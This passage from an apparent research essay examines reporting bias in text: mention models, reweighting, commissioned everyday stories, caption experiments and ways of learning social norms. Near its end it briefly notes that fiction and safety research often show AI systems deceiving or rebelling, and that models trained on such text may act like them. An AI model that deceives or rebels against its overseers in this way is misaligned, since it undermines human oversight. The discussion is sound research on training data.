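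These tests also don't measure how well a model can tell whether a reported act followed a norm or broke it, which is a difficult part of learning from reports. For scenes with a completed act, the instructions tell the model whether the person followed the norm. The *Moral Stories* test also identifies the proper act. A real account of a man who returned a wallet comes with no such label. The results therefore show only that a model can often name a rule once it knows that someone kept or broke one.

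They also do not show that the norms are correct. The researchers told Claude to treat the original norms as fixed and not to check them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that matching a reference norm does not show that a community endorses it.

### How the original bias survives

Good annotation can't make up for situations that annotators never see. Many of the situations in Social Chemistry 101 come from confessions, an advice column or a forum that favours open disputes. The everyday stories help, but they too are about something happening. If nobody breaks or wonders about a rule, as with Holleman's marriage rules, annotators may never see a situation that brings it to mind.

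Building the datasets involves further selection. Emelin and colleagues excluded controversial and value-neutral norms from *Moral Stories*, so the stories can't show how much people disagree. Workers then chose one norm from a short list, with instructions to "pick ONE norm that strikes you as interesting". Interest therefore influenced which norms got a story, and it is also one reason writers over-report violations.

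The paper describes workers choosing among three norms, although the instruction sheet mentions two. If workers chose at random from three, they would select each norm a third of the time. Their preferences can therefore make a popular norm appear at most three times as often as it would by chance, but can remove a dull one completely. Researchers who keep a record of the rejected norms can measure this effect by comparing them with the chosen ones.

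The workers' own norms can also enter a story through the acts they invent. In one story about respecting others at work, James wants to eat lunch at his desk. He follows the norm if he fetches a salad and breaks it if he fetches a curry from an Indian takeaway, which annoys his colleagues. Many people would agree with the general rule but see nothing wrong with the curry. A model trained on the story would learn one writer's idea of disrespect, with the same label as a rule that nearly everyone accepts.

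## Modelling what writers leave out

A writer's omissions can also be evidence if we know something about why writers omit things. A mention model is an explicit model of which true facts a writer will state or omit. Researchers can invert such a model to estimate what happened from what the writer mentions.

### What to infer from silence

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 written accounts of one person lending money to another. In 60, the writer mentions that the borrower repaid, in 140 that the borrower defaulted, and in 800 neither. The researcher wants to know what share of the borrowers repaid.

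One option is to ignore the 800 accounts that don't give the outcome. Repayment then makes up 60 of the remaining 200, or 30%. This is a fair estimate if the outcomes are missing at random, which means that whether a writer leaves out a fact may depend on other things the researcher can see, but not on the fact itself. Doppa, Sorower and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Rules from Incomplete Examples via Implicit Mention Models*, give the example of a doctor who skips a test because other test results have made it unnecessary. The doctor's decision doesn't depend on what the skipped test would have shown.

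People who write about loans probably decide what to mention based on the outcome. Readers will assume that the borrower repaid unless told otherwise, so a writer can leave repayment out but has a reason to mention a default. If writers mentioned every default, all 800 accounts that don't state the outcome would be cases of repayment, and 860 of the 1,000 borrowers, or 86%, would have repaid.

If we assume, more cautiously, that writers mention 90% of defaults, the 140 reported defaults would represent about 156 real ones, so about 84% of borrowers repaid. Only about 16 of the 800 accounts that don't mention the outcome would involve a default, so leaving it out would be strong evidence of repayment.

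The answer depends entirely on the share of defaults that writers mention. The table shows what follows from five different assumptions about it.

| Share of defaults mentioned (assumed) | Share of repayments mentioned (implied) | Over-reporting factor k | Share of borrowers who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0% | 14 | 86% |
| 90% | 7.1% | 13 | 84% |
| 50% | 8.3% | 6 | 72% |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 30% |
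| 15% | 90% | 0.17 | 7% |

Every row fits the 1,000 accounts perfectly. A researcher who ignores the silent accounts in effect chooses the row where k is 1, perhaps without realizing it. Doppa and colleagues point out that, in general, no statistical test can determine from the data alone whether facts are missing at random. But the estimate changes little between the top two rows, so a researcher who is confident that writers mention nearly all defaults doesn't need the exact figure.

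Treating silence as the expected outcome also requires knowing which outcome people expect. A program that chose the rule consistent with the most accounts would choose the wrong one, because 86% of accounts are consistent with "borrowers repay" and 94% with "borrowers default", which only 60 accounts contradict. The program needs other evidence of what people expect, such as complaints about the borrower or phrases like "failed to repay".

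### From facts to mentions

*Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that learns general rules from news reports together with a model of what reporters mention. The program keeps facts separate from mentions because a reporter may not mention that a team lost a match. The table shows how the researchers linked the two.

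| Idea | Rule in the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Writers mention facts | FACT P ⇒ MENTION P | If Denver won, the report names Denver as the winner |
| Writers tell the truth | MENTION P ⇒ FACT P | If the report names Denver as the winner, Denver won |
| Some facts follow from others | FACT P ⇒ FACT Q | If one team won, the other lost |
| Writers don't state what readers can infer | MENTION P and FACT Q ⇒ not MENTION Q | A report that names the winner doesn't add that the other team lost |
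| Writers prevent false inferences | MENTION P(x, y) and FACT Q(x, z), where y and z differ ⇒ MENTION Q(x, z) | A report that calls a man Egyptian-born also says that he is Canadian |

The last example comes from a news story that began, "Ahmed Said Khadr, an Egyptian-born Canadian". A reader told only that Khadr was born in Egypt would have assumed he was an Egyptian citizen. Grice did not discuss this case, but Sorower and colleagues treat it as a consequence of his maxim of truthfulness, because writers should not mislead readers by omission. The reporter could have written "non-Egyptian", but news writers strongly prefer to say what someone is, so under the rule the writer mentions the true citizenship.

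These rules conflict. A writer can't mention every true fact and also leave out whatever readers can infer. Sorower and colleagues deal with this by using Markov Logic, a system that gives each rule a weight instead of treating it as absolute. A "world" here is a complete list of what happened and what the writer mentioned. Its probability is proportional to

exp(sum of the weights of all the rule instances that hold in it)

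If two worlds differ only in that one satisfies an extra instance of a rule with weight 2, that world is e² (about 7.4) times as probable. A rule with weight 0 has no effect.

The program must learn the weights from mentions alone, since it isn't given the unmentioned facts. It first proposes rules that connect facts, and keeps those whose conditions occur often enough and whose conclusions most often accompany them. It derives the matching mention rules automatically. It then uses expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current weights to estimate the facts that writers left out, and the maximization step adjusts the weights to fit the completed data better. In the experiments, the program repeated these steps between two and eight times.

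This lets the program learn from incomplete reports. If a report names only the winner, the program can fill in a probable loser, and the completed record then supports the rule that one team's win is the other's loss. But a wrong guess can also become evidence for the rule that produced it.

### Football, citizenship and hijacked ships

Sorower and colleagues first tested the program on artificial reports, which they made by deleting facts from a database of American professional football games. Each report included one fact about who won or lost and one about which team was at home or away, and omitted each remaining fact with probability q. The program trained on 235 games at a time. The last two columns of the table show how often it worked out a complete and correct record of a game it had not trained on.

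| q in training | Facts mentioned in training | Complete records in training | Correct on tests with the same q | Correct on tests with q = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 91% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.33 | 81% | 31% | 99% | 85% |
| 0.50 | 69% | 9% | 98% | 87% |
| 0.67 | 64% | 6% | 92% | 66% |
| 0.83 | 52% | 0.4% | 61% | 54% |
| 0.97 | 42% | 0% | 41% | 41% |

A program trained on fairly full reports could interpret very sparse ones. Even with no complete records in its training data, it reconstructed 41% of games and got 85% of individual facts right, but it also learned some false rules, including that the home team always wins.

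The artificial test had no missing-at-random baseline, so it doesn't show how much the mention rules contributed. Sorower and colleagues made that comparison on real news, using a baseline that learned rules in a similar way but assumed that omissions did not depend on the missing facts. The football figures below are percentages of the games that a program with the correct rules could have reconstructed. The other figures are the probabilities each method gave to the answer the researchers treated as correct.

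| Subject | What the article left out | Mention model | Missing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Various facts about the game | 100% | 50% |
| People | Citizenship | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| People | Birthplace | 1.000 | 0.565 |
| Hijacked ships | Owner's country | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Hijacked ships | Country whose flag the ship flew | 1.000 | 0.519 |

The football result is the most convincing, because knowing who won settles who lost. The program trained on 56 games from news articles and was tested on 55 from the 2010 season. No test article stated all the facts in any of the rules, so the program had to infer missing facts for every article.

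Sorower and colleagues also argue that facts were not missing at random from the football reports. Exactly one of the winner and the loser was mentioned in 57% of the training games and 98% of the test games. If writers mentioned each independently and with the same probability, exactly one would be mentioned in at most half of games on average. But writers may simply find winners more interesting. If they independently mentioned one result 73% of the time and the other 34%, they would produce the same training figures. The web counts of won and lost races also support this explanation.

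The citizenship articles mentioned people's citizenship 583 times and their birthplace 25 times. The two appeared together only six times, and in two of those cases the countries differed. Most of the other people were probably born in their country of citizenship, but a probability of 1.000 is too high because some citizens are born abroad.

The ships are the closest of these cases to a social norm, because owners can choose a foreign flag. Of 41 stories about hijackings, 16 gave both the owner's country and the flag, and the two differed in 14 of them. The other 25 gave only one. The mention model treats the owner's country and the flag as the same for those 25 ships, which would mean that they matched for 66% of all the ships. If all 25 had foreign flags, the figure would be 5%. Reporters may not have known the other country, and Sorower and colleagues report no check against a shipping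 register. The probability of 1.000 therefore measures the model's confidence rather than its accuracy.

### Counting silence as agreement

Doppa and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the mention model, tested a simpler method that counts a case as consistent with a rule unless the text contradicts it. They compared it with counting only cases in which the writer states the outcome. In the loan example, the first method gives 86% and the second gives 30%.

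Doppa and colleagues proved that if writers are more likely to mention violations of a rule than cases that follow it, counting only stated outcomes makes the rule look less reliable than it is. The estimated odds that the rule holds are too low by exactly the factor by which violations are over-reported. Counting unstated outcomes as following the rule makes it look too reliable, but the error is small when writers mention nearly every violation. For the rule that citizens of a country were born there, counting only stated outcomes gave a score of 0.675, while counting unstated outcomes as following the rule gave 0.993. Citing Wikipedia, they put the true figure above 0.97.

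They also tried both methods on the script of a hijacking. A news story may report that pirates captured a ship without mentioning that they attacked it first. The program learned from stories about 25 ships and predicted unmentioned events for another ten. It was right 96% of the time when it treated unmentioned events as consistent with the script, compared with 72% when it used only stated events and 58% for a standard method that ignores the bias.

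One reason to be careful about using this method for norms is that it can fail when writers omit too much. In a test on artificial data made from the records of 267 heart patients, its accuracy was between 83% and 98% when up to 60% of the predictable values were missing, but about 20% when 80% were missing. That test was harder than the loan example in one respect, because it also hid facts the rules needed as their starting point. But in the loan example, writers who mention 90% of defaults leave out 93% of repayments, and writers probably omit many norms even more often.

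The other reason is that rules differ in how often people write about violations. Doppa and colleagues proved that counting silence as agreement ranks rules correctly by reliability, but their proof assumes that writers are equally likely to mention violations of any rule. Suppose 5% of people break one rule and writers mention 90% of those violations, while 30% break another and writers mention 10%. The text will contradict the first rule in 4.5% of cases and the second in 3%, so the second will look more reliable even though people break it six times as often.

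Raghavan and Mooney (2013), in *Online Inference-Rule Learning from Natural-Language Extractions*, treated how often a kind of fact is mentioned as a clue to whether readers can infer it. Their program found facts in the same article that shared a person, place or other item, and wrote rules for inferring the less frequently mentioned kind of fact from the more frequently mentioned kind. For example, it learned that someone who leads a country is probably a citizen of it. It estimated each rule's reliability from how closely related its words are in WordNet, a dictionary-like database.

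The researchers trained and tested the program on 10,000 news articles about terrorism, and combined its rules with those from an older program. They then judged its conclusions for 40 articles by hand. When the program drew an average of one conclusion per article, 81% were correct, or 90% after the researchers removed four kinds of fact that were hard to infer. Weights from expectation-maximization did slightly better on the top 25 conclusions but much worse on the rest, possibly because there were too few examples of the rarely mentioned facts.

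However, an action's frequency in text is a risky guide to how common it is in life. Writers seldom mention that a diner paid, because nearly all diners do, or that a diner attacked the waiter, because hardly any do. A program that relied on frequency alone could treat both as too ordinary to mention. Raghavan and Mooney's program avoids some of these mistakes by requiring facts to appear together, but people rarely state routine conduct even once.

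### Separating what is there from what people mention

Photographs offer a way to check what people leave out. Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, note that people describe a yellow Vespa as yellow but don't usually say so of bananas. A program that learns directly from captions will tend to copy this habit. Misra and colleagues instead trained one classifier to estimate whether something is in a picture and another to estimate whether a person would mention it. They combined the two as follows:

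P(mentioned) = P(present) × P(mentioned if present) + P(absent) × P(mentioned if absent)

Training compares only the combined prediction with the captions, so the program can classify bananas as yellow and still correctly predict that the captions won't mention their color.

The researchers trained the program on about 80,000 photographs and tested it on 73 kinds of object that had full labels. They scored each program out of 100 on how well it ranked pictures containing an object above pictures without it. An ordinary program trained on captions scored 63.7, theirs scored 66.8, and one trained on the full labels scored 76.3. Modelling the omissions therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between training on captions and training on full labels.

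The new method roughly doubled the score on Flickr photographs, from 5.7 to 11.2. But this test compared the method's predictions with tags that users had chosen, so it shows that the method got better at predicting what people mention, not at detecting what is there.

Misra and colleagues also tested whether a single mention rate for each word would be enough. The ordinary program scored 34.0 at predicting which words appear in captions. Adding fixed mention rates raised the score only to 34.3, while rates that depended on the picture raised it to 36.3. For example, people mention a fence between a bear and a person but may ignore one at a football match. *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2022) makes a similar point about topic labels for articles. Someone is unlikely to forget the label "Italy" when the word is in the article's subject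 line, but may forget it when the article is about Italy and the subject line doesn't name it.

These results support using a mention model whose rates vary with the situation. However, the program had pictures of the bananas, while someone reading an account of a loan has no picture of the repayment. The reader usually has to infer both what happened and what the writer chose to mention from the same few sentences.

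### Reweighting by the chance of being reported

If researchers know how likely each kind of event is to be reported, they can give more weight to the kinds that people seldom report. If a kind of event has a one in four chance of being reported, each report counts as four events. In the loan example, each reported default counts as about 1.1 defaults if writers report 90% of them, and each reported repayment counts as about 14 repayments.

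Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, developed this approach for records that list only positive cases, such as medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient with no diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. Whether patients see a doctor depends partly on how severe their symptoms are and on their social and economic position. As with the loans, you can't tell from the records alone whether a disease is rare or under-diagnosed.

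Bekker and colleagues assume that the chance of being recorded depends on fewer characteristics than the outcome does. Their program uses expectation-maximization to estimate the outcomes and the recording rates together. On eight datasets, it generally did better than methods that assumed a single recording rate. But the researchers had removed labels artificially, with chances of recording between 20% and 80%, and they gave the program the list of characteristics that affected those chances.

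Norms are harder because the same characteristics often affect both conduct and reporting. For example, the seriousness of an offence influences how many people commit it and how many write about it. Reporting rates can also be far below 20%. In the dinner example, each mention of a guest who came stood for 10,000 guests, so one extra mention would have added 10,000 to the estimate. Reweighting also can't estimate how common an act is if nobody mentions it.

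In *Unifying Knowledge Base Completion with PU Learning to Mitigate the Observation Bias*, Schouterden, Bekker and colleagues (2022) examined how accurate the reporting rates need to be. They took a large database of facts about people and places, treated it as complete, and deleted facts at known rates. They then estimated how reliable various general rules were. In one test, they kept 50% of the facts about one group, such as actors, and 30% of the facts about everyone else. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimates.

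| Reporting rates used | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None (treats missing facts as false) | 13.8 |
| The correct average for everyone | 2.8 |
| The correct rate for each group | 1.8 |
| 50% and 20% (second rate too low) | 7.1 |
| 50% and 40% (second rate too high) | 3.7 |

Rough guesses were much better than ignoring the omissions. But a single correct average rate did better than separate rates when one of the separate rates was off by ten percentage points. Someone studying norms may therefore find one well-measured overall rate more useful than separate guesses for each kind of person or source.

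### Would this work for social norms?

None of these studies fitted a mention model to social norms. Someone could do so with the loan example, by taking as the rule that borrowers repay and estimating how often writers mention repayment and default. However, several things that were true of football would not be true of loans.

A mention model like Sorower and colleagues' deals with facts that writers leave out of an account, but not with events that nobody writes about. This matters little for professional football, where nearly every game gets a report, but it matters for loans, because most are never written about. If people are ten times as likely to write about a loan that ended in default as one that was repaid, the estimate that 84% of the borrowers in the accounts repaid implies that about 98% of all borrowers did. A researcher would have to correct for which loans people write about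 as well as for the outcomes they leave out.

Writers also prefer to mention interesting facts, as Doppa, Nasresfahani and colleagues recognized when they described text as biased towards "novelty and surprise". A model based only on what readers can infer would predict that writers mention an unpaid debt of five dollars as readily as one of five thousand. Sorower and colleagues say their framework could include a preference for surprising, recent or striking facts, but they did not test this. Including this preference would require learning more weights from the same mentions.

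The rule about preventing false inferences assumes that the writer knows what happened and wants the reader to know it. A borrower who defaulted may prefer to leave that out. Other writers may have told the story before the loan was due, when there was no outcome to report. Sources also differ in what they over-report, so a model fitted to one may be wrong about the others.

Even a correct model of what writers mention would mainly recover descriptive norms, which are what people usually do. Writers leave out what they think readers will assume, whether or not anyone approves of it. In an office where everyone arrives ten minutes late to the Monday meeting, an employee describing the meeting to a colleague has no reason to mention the late start. A program might correctly infer from this omission that lateness is usual, but it would need other evidence, such as complaints, to learn that people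 disapprove.

The most direct remedy is to find out what happened in some of the silent cases. The researcher could contact the writers of a random 100 of the 800 silent accounts. If 97 of them said that the borrower had repaid, about 776 of the 800 probably did, and the overall share would be about 84%. This would show which row of the loan table is roughly right, if the writers answered honestly and those who replied were typical. To learn about loans that nobody wrote about, the researcher would still need to survey lenders.

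When a survey is impractical, the researcher could compare two incomplete lists, as with the gunshot patients in Boston. This method is called mark and recapture, and the Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News* describes a proposal by Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan to use it to estimate the true number of under-reported events. The method would work less well for private loans between friends, which are unlikely to appear on any list unless something goes wrong.

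## Asking people to write down ordinary conduct

A researcher can pay people to write down what other writers left out, instead of estimating it. Because the researcher chooses the subject, an event doesn't have to be worth telling to get into the corpus.

Blogs show how much unprompted writers leave out. *Detecting Everyday Scenarios in Narrative Texts* (Wanzare, Roth and Pinkal, 2019) quotes a blogger who went looking for a meal in Sham Shui Po, Hong Kong. The blogger says one restaurant was full and describes the dishes at the next, including tripe and a "1000-year-old-egg", but never mentions a waiter, a menu, ordering or a bill.

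Wanzare and colleagues searched 504 blog stories for passages about 200 everyday activities, and counted a passage only if it stated more than one step of the activity. Although they had picked stories that seemed likely to contain at least one of the activities, only three described taking a bath and three described changing a baby's nappy, while 16 described going on vacation. Nineteen of the activities didn't appear at all. People take baths far more often than vacations, so personal blogs have much the same bias toward unusual events as the news.

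### Collections of everyday scripts

The simplest kind of commissioned text is an event sequence description, a list of short phrases that give the steps of an activity in order. The DeScript collection has about 4,000 of these lists for 40 activities. The lists are easy to compare, but they describe an activity in general rather than a particular occasion.

Modi, Anikina and colleagues (2017) collected full stories for *InScript* by asking people to write about ten activities, including riding a bus, getting a haircut and borrowing a library book. After trying several versions of the instructions, they asked for at least 150 words, written as if explaining the activity to a child. The 190 writers, all native English speakers living in the United States, earned 50 cents a story and took about nine minutes on each. They wrote 100 stories per activity, and the researchers discarded 9% for poor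 quality, which left 910.

These stories stay much closer to the script than unprompted ones. About 58% of their verbs describe steps of the activity, compared with 31% in the restaurant stories from "Dinners from Hell". The two teams counted verbs somewhat differently, but the difference in method is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Writers still leave things out. More than a third of those who described a flight mentioned fastening their seat belt, but none mentioned unfastening it. Treating these shares as frequencies would imply that most passengers never fasten their seat belts and that the rest never unfasten them. Modi and colleagues see this as a feature of scripts, which contain the steps that stand out in people's minds rather than every step that has to happen. Asking people for accounts therefore reduces reporting bias but doesn't remove it, and an act's absence from 90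 stories about flying is still poor evidence that passengers don't do it.

### Turning stories into a graph

Scheherazade, a system built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, learns from a few dozen commissioned stories how a situation usually unfolds. In *Learning Knowledge to Support Domain-Independent Narrative Intelligence*, Li (2015) preferred such stories to news articles, which may describe many rare incidents at restaurants but not what normally happens there.

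Li gave each writer a one-line situation, such as John and Sally going on a date at a movie theater, and asked for 10 to 20 sentences covering everything from beginning to end. Each sentence had to contain one activity and, if possible, one verb. The system then builds what Li calls a plot graph, in several steps:

1. It groups sentences with similar meanings, so that "John walked into the bank" and "John entered the bank" become one event.
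2. It works out which events come before which others.
3. It identifies events that exclude each other, as paying in cash and paying by card normally would.
4. It marks some events as optional, along with any that depend on them.

About 60 to 80 stories were enough to build a graph of a situation with 40 to 50 events. At 60 cents to a dollar per story, a graph cost between $36 and $80.

The instructions also excluded some useful evidence about norms. Li told writers to avoid conditional sentences and direct speech because programs had trouble analysing them. But people often state rules as conditionals ("if someone is ahead of you, you wait"), and direct speech gives the exact words of an apology or a polite refusal. Language models can now analyse such sentences, so a new collection wouldn't need these restrictions.

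### What an agent did with and without the stories

Quixote, a later Georgia Tech system, uses the stories to train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, tested it in a simulated bank robbery where John the robber, Sally the teller and the police had 97 possible actions between them.

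The researchers used 60 commissioned stories about how a robbery would go. The system grouped and ordered the events into about 350,000 possible plots, most of which differed only slightly in order. It compared the wording of each event with the names of the 97 actions and dropped any event that matched none of them. It arranged the remaining plots as a tree, in which each path from the root to a tip is one complete plot. The agent earned up to 2 points for an action that moved it along a path, depending on how closely the action matched the event. It lost 1 point for any other action, but could still take one if it needed to.

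The table shows what the agent learned to do. The threshold is how similar an event and an action had to be for the system to treat them as the same.

| Source of the rewards | Plots left | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching any ending, no stories | none | The police arrived at once and arrested John before he took any money |
| John leaving with the money, no stories | none | John walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and left, without dealing with anyone |
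| Stories, threshold 0.8 | 3 | The robbery followed one of the plots, but the police never appeared |
| Stories, threshold 0.7 | 52 | The robbery followed one of the plots, and closely resembled the result when the researchers matched events to actions by hand |
| Stories, threshold 0.6 | 2,936 | The robbery technically followed a plot, but John showed Sally his gun to complete many unrelated events |

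At the lowest threshold, the system matched events to actions that had little to do with them. For example, it matched "John sees Sally" to an action even though no action corresponded to that event.

The stories changed what the agent did. But Harrison and Riedl counted a result as a success if it followed one of the plots, and the agent earned points for following them. The experiment therefore shows that the rewards worked, but not that people would find the behaviour natural.

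It also doesn't show that the agent learned right from wrong, since the agent learned how to rob a bank in the expected way. The stories describe a script, and a script is a guide to acceptable conduct only if the activity itself is acceptable. The script may not even be a good guide to real robberies, because the researchers asked for stories of how people *thought* a robbery would happen, and most of the writers had presumably learned about robberies from films.

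An everyday errand is a better test of whether stories can teach norms. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) describes a robot that has to collect a prescription as quickly as possible. If only speed and cost counted, the robot would learn to rob the pharmacy, but with rewards from stories it would learn to wait in line and pay. Harrison and Riedl, in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested this idea in a simple simulation called Pharmacy World and reported that their agent learned believable behaviour. Hardly anyone would blog about the steps that the system derived from commissioned stories, which Discover lists as standing in line, handing over the prescription and paying the cashier.

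### Villains and unusual plots

Stories contain bad conduct as well as good, so a system that learns from them needs some way to avoid copying the bad. According to Georgia Tech, Quixote is rewarded for acting like the protagonist, but not for acting like the antagonist or at random. Mark Riedl, one of its developers, told Science Friday that writers almost inevitably give their protagonists the values the writers themselves cherish.

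This is plausible for stories about collecting a prescription, where the protagonist is a customer, but it fails for the robbery, where the protagonist is the robber. In that experiment, the system also rewarded an action by any character if it advanced the plot. The pharmacy stories seem to have lacked villains mainly because of the topic chosen. Anyone using existing stories, whose protagonists include thieves, liars and unfaithful spouses, would need a separate way to tell which acts the writer approved of.

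To filter out unusual plots, the researchers relied on agreement among writers. The system discards a sentence if it doesn't resemble enough others to form an event. This removes one writer's odd invention, but not an embellishment that many writers have picked up from the same films. It can also remove conduct that is real but uncommon. Modi and colleagues similarly added a new category of event only if they expected it in at least five stories. When one writer mentioned airing the bathroom after a bath, which may well be a firm rule in some households, they moved it to a category called "other".

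### Remembered and imagined occasions

The robbery stories were imagined, whereas the *InScript* writers were supposed to describe something they had done. This difference seems to affect how much ordinary detail people include.

Sap, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Imagined versus Remembered Stories*, compared 6,854 short, diary-like stories of three kinds. Some people wrote about a memorable recent experience and summarized it. Three to six months later, some of them received their own summary and retold the story. Other writers received only a summary and invented a story from it.

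The researchers measured how far each story followed the expected course of events. They used the language model GPT-3 to calculate the probability of each sentence in two ways, then took the difference:

sequentiality = [log P(sentence given topic and earlier sentences) − log P(sentence given topic)] / length of sentence

A high value means the earlier sentences make the next one much easier to predict. Imagined stories had the highest average, followed by retold stories and then freshly remembered ones. This suggests that people rely more on the usual script when they invent a story, and that memories become more like the script over time.

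For 240 of the stories, eight readers also marked which sentences described a new event and whether the event was major or minor, and expected or surprising. Remembered stories had higher proportions of minor events and of expected events than imagined stories did. The proportions of major and surprising events did not differ reliably.

This gives some reason to ask about a real, recent occasion when the aim is to learn what people do. Asking people to imagine a typical occasion is better suited to learning what they think usually happens. But Sap and colleagues asked for memorable experiences, so their results may not hold for routine ones, such as a trip to the pharmacy. The people who invented stories also had only a short summary to work from, which could explain why they included fewer small events. And the comparison can't show whether the remembered details were accurate.

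### How far instructions can change what people mention

The clearest evidence that instructions affect reporting bias comes from an experiment by Kamath and colleagues, who had four groups of annotators describe the same 100 photographs. Annotators had to write at least eight words, with no upper limit. One group followed the instructions for COCO, an older dataset, which don't ask for any of the four omitted kinds of information. Two groups followed the instructions for newer datasets, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, which ask for counts and positions. The last group followed instructions that asked for all four kinds. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

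| Kind of information | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Asking for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counts | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Absences | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before or after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People evidently can describe what is absent from a picture, or what probably happened before it, but they seldom do so unless someone asks. Asking for one kind of information did little to elicit the others. When Kamath and colleagues gave annotators the COCO instructions for 50 of the photographs and required at least 50 words per caption, the shares of captions that mentioned positions and counts roughly doubled, but no caption mentioned anything absent from the picture or anything that happened before or after it.

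Larger models and training sets were a poor substitute for asking people to write this information down. Of five models trained on web captions, the smallest scored 30.6% on a four-way test of positions and the largest scored 28.4%, where guessing would get 25%. On negation, the scores were 11.5% and 12.7%, well below guessing. Counting improved from 43.4% to 59.0%, and counts were also the kind of information that appeared most often in the captions. Several commercial models from 2024 scored above 90% on positions, but their developers haven't published the training data, so their success could come from scale, commissioned descriptions or both.

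Kamath and colleagues could not afford to commission a full training set. As a partial test, they trained an existing model on about 26,000 more examples, of which 39% involved counting, the same share they had obtained with their own instructions. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. Training it on the same number of ordinary examples instead raised the score to 50.7%. The difference between the two results is about 19 questions out of 507, which is encouraging but small.

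All of this concerns pictures, which an annotator can look at again to count the people. Someone describing how people behaved at last month's dinner has to rely on memory. The work with photographs also shows only that people will give a particular kind of information when asked for it, and a researcher who doesn't know that a rule exists won't know to ask about it.

### Costs and failures

Money is not the main obstacle to studying a few situations. At Li's prices, stories about 1,000 situations would cost between $36,000 and $80,000. Researchers would also have to prepare and annotate the data, which took about 500 hours for *InScript*, though a language model could now do much of that work. The resulting collection would still be tiny compared with the text that developers use for pretraining.

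A more serious problem is that somebody has to name each situation in advance. Wanzare and colleagues started with the activities on every published list they could find, and still added 58 more after reading a sample of blogs. If nobody breaks or discusses a rule, as with those Holleman found among the Shona, the person writing the list may never think of the situation it governs.

Writers may also describe what people ought to do. Asking them to explain an activity to a child probably encourages this, because an adult describing a bus ride to a child would likely mention paying the fare but not putting a bag on the next seat. The stories would then mix descriptive and injunctive norms, without labels to distinguish them. Wanzare and colleagues call such texts "kind of unnatural" because they are so explicit, but that is an advantage for this purpose.

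The writers come from narrow groups. The *InScript* writers were all Americans who did small paid tasks online, so their stories can't show how people in Lagos or Osaka board a bus. Each writer also produced about five stories, so one person's habits can appear several times.

Some writers also try to make the task interesting. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, in *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd*, collected 30 stories about fast-food restaurants and 38 about a date at a movie theater. By the researchers' count, the restaurant stories contained 21 different events and the date stories 56, including rare ones such as "Sally slaps John". Some of this difference arises because dates vary more than visits to fast-food restaurants, but the slap looks like a writer's attempt to liven up the story. Workers on *Moral Stories* were encouraged to do this by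 instructions to choose a norm they found interesting.

Having a language model write the accounts would be cheaper, but the model learned from text with the same omissions. GPT-4 wrote much of the training text for LLaVA-1.5, under instructions to include counts and positions. Kamath and colleagues found that many of those it supplied were wrong. Newer models make fewer such mistakes with pictures, but a model has never visited a pharmacy and so can't describe a visit from memory.

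### A prompt for the last ordinary occasion

Many of these problems come from letting the writer choose or invent the occasion. A prompt could instead ask for the most recent one:

> Think of the last time someone invited you to dinner at their home, whether or not you went. Please use that occasion even if nothing interesting happened. Write down what you and the other people did, in order, from the invitation to the end of the evening. Include things that seem too obvious to mention. Don't change anything to improve the story or to make anyone look better. If you can't remember something, say so.

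The words "whether or not you went" matter because a question about the last dinner someone attended would exclude everyone who didn't show up. After the story, the researcher should ask about particular acts: when the guest was due, when they arrived, whether they brought anything, and whether they thanked the host. To learn what the guest held back from doing and whether others would have approved, the researcher could add, "Was there anything you wanted to do but didn't? What would the others have thought if you had?"

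The evidence for this wording is indirect. The comparison of remembered and imagined stories supports asking about a real, recent occasion, though it covered only memorable experiences. The photograph experiments support asking separate questions, because asking generally for more detail mostly produced more of what people already mentioned. The reason for asking about "the last time" comes from the logic of sampling, since this wording stops writers from picking their best story. None of these studies tested such a prompt on social conduct. A researcher could test it cheaply by giving half the writers this prompt and half a plain request for a story about a dinner invitation, then comparing how many routine acts and violations each group reports.

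If 1,000 people answer honestly and 2% of guests don't turn up, about 20 of the accounts will describe a no-show. The researcher could then estimate that the true rate is between roughly 1% and 3% without assuming a value for k. Some people who stayed away will be too embarrassed to admit it, so the estimate may be too low.

Asking people only about their latest invitation would count each person once, however many invitations they receive. Suppose 90 people get two invitations a year and always go, while ten get one every week and skip half of them. About 5% of the latest invitations would end in a no-show, compared with about 37% of all invitations over the year. The researcher needs to ask how often each person gets invited, and give more weight to the answers of those who get invited more.

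## Changing the mix of text a language model is trained on

Commissioned accounts of ordinary conduct would make up a tiny part of a pretraining corpus, so a developer may prefer to change the corpus itself, either by removing one kind of text (filtering) or by raising the share of another (upsampling). Developers can upsample by repeating documents they already have or by adding new ones, which a language model usually writes.

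In the dinner example, 40 of the 50 mentions were of no-shows, although only 2% of guests were no-shows. To make the text match the actual rate, a developer could keep only about one in 200 mentions of no-shows, or raise the mentions of guests who came from 10 to 1,960. Either correction requires knowing the actual rate.

The clearest experiments with these methods concern AI systems as characters in text. Novels, films and safety research often focus on machines that deceive or rebel, plausibly for the same reasons that newspapers cover murder so heavily. Developers train a language model on such text and then tell it that it is an AI assistant, so it may act as the AI systems in the text do. This case is convenient to study because text about AI is a small part of the web, a word search can find most of it, and researchers can observe how the model behaves as an assistant.

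### Four mixes of text about AI

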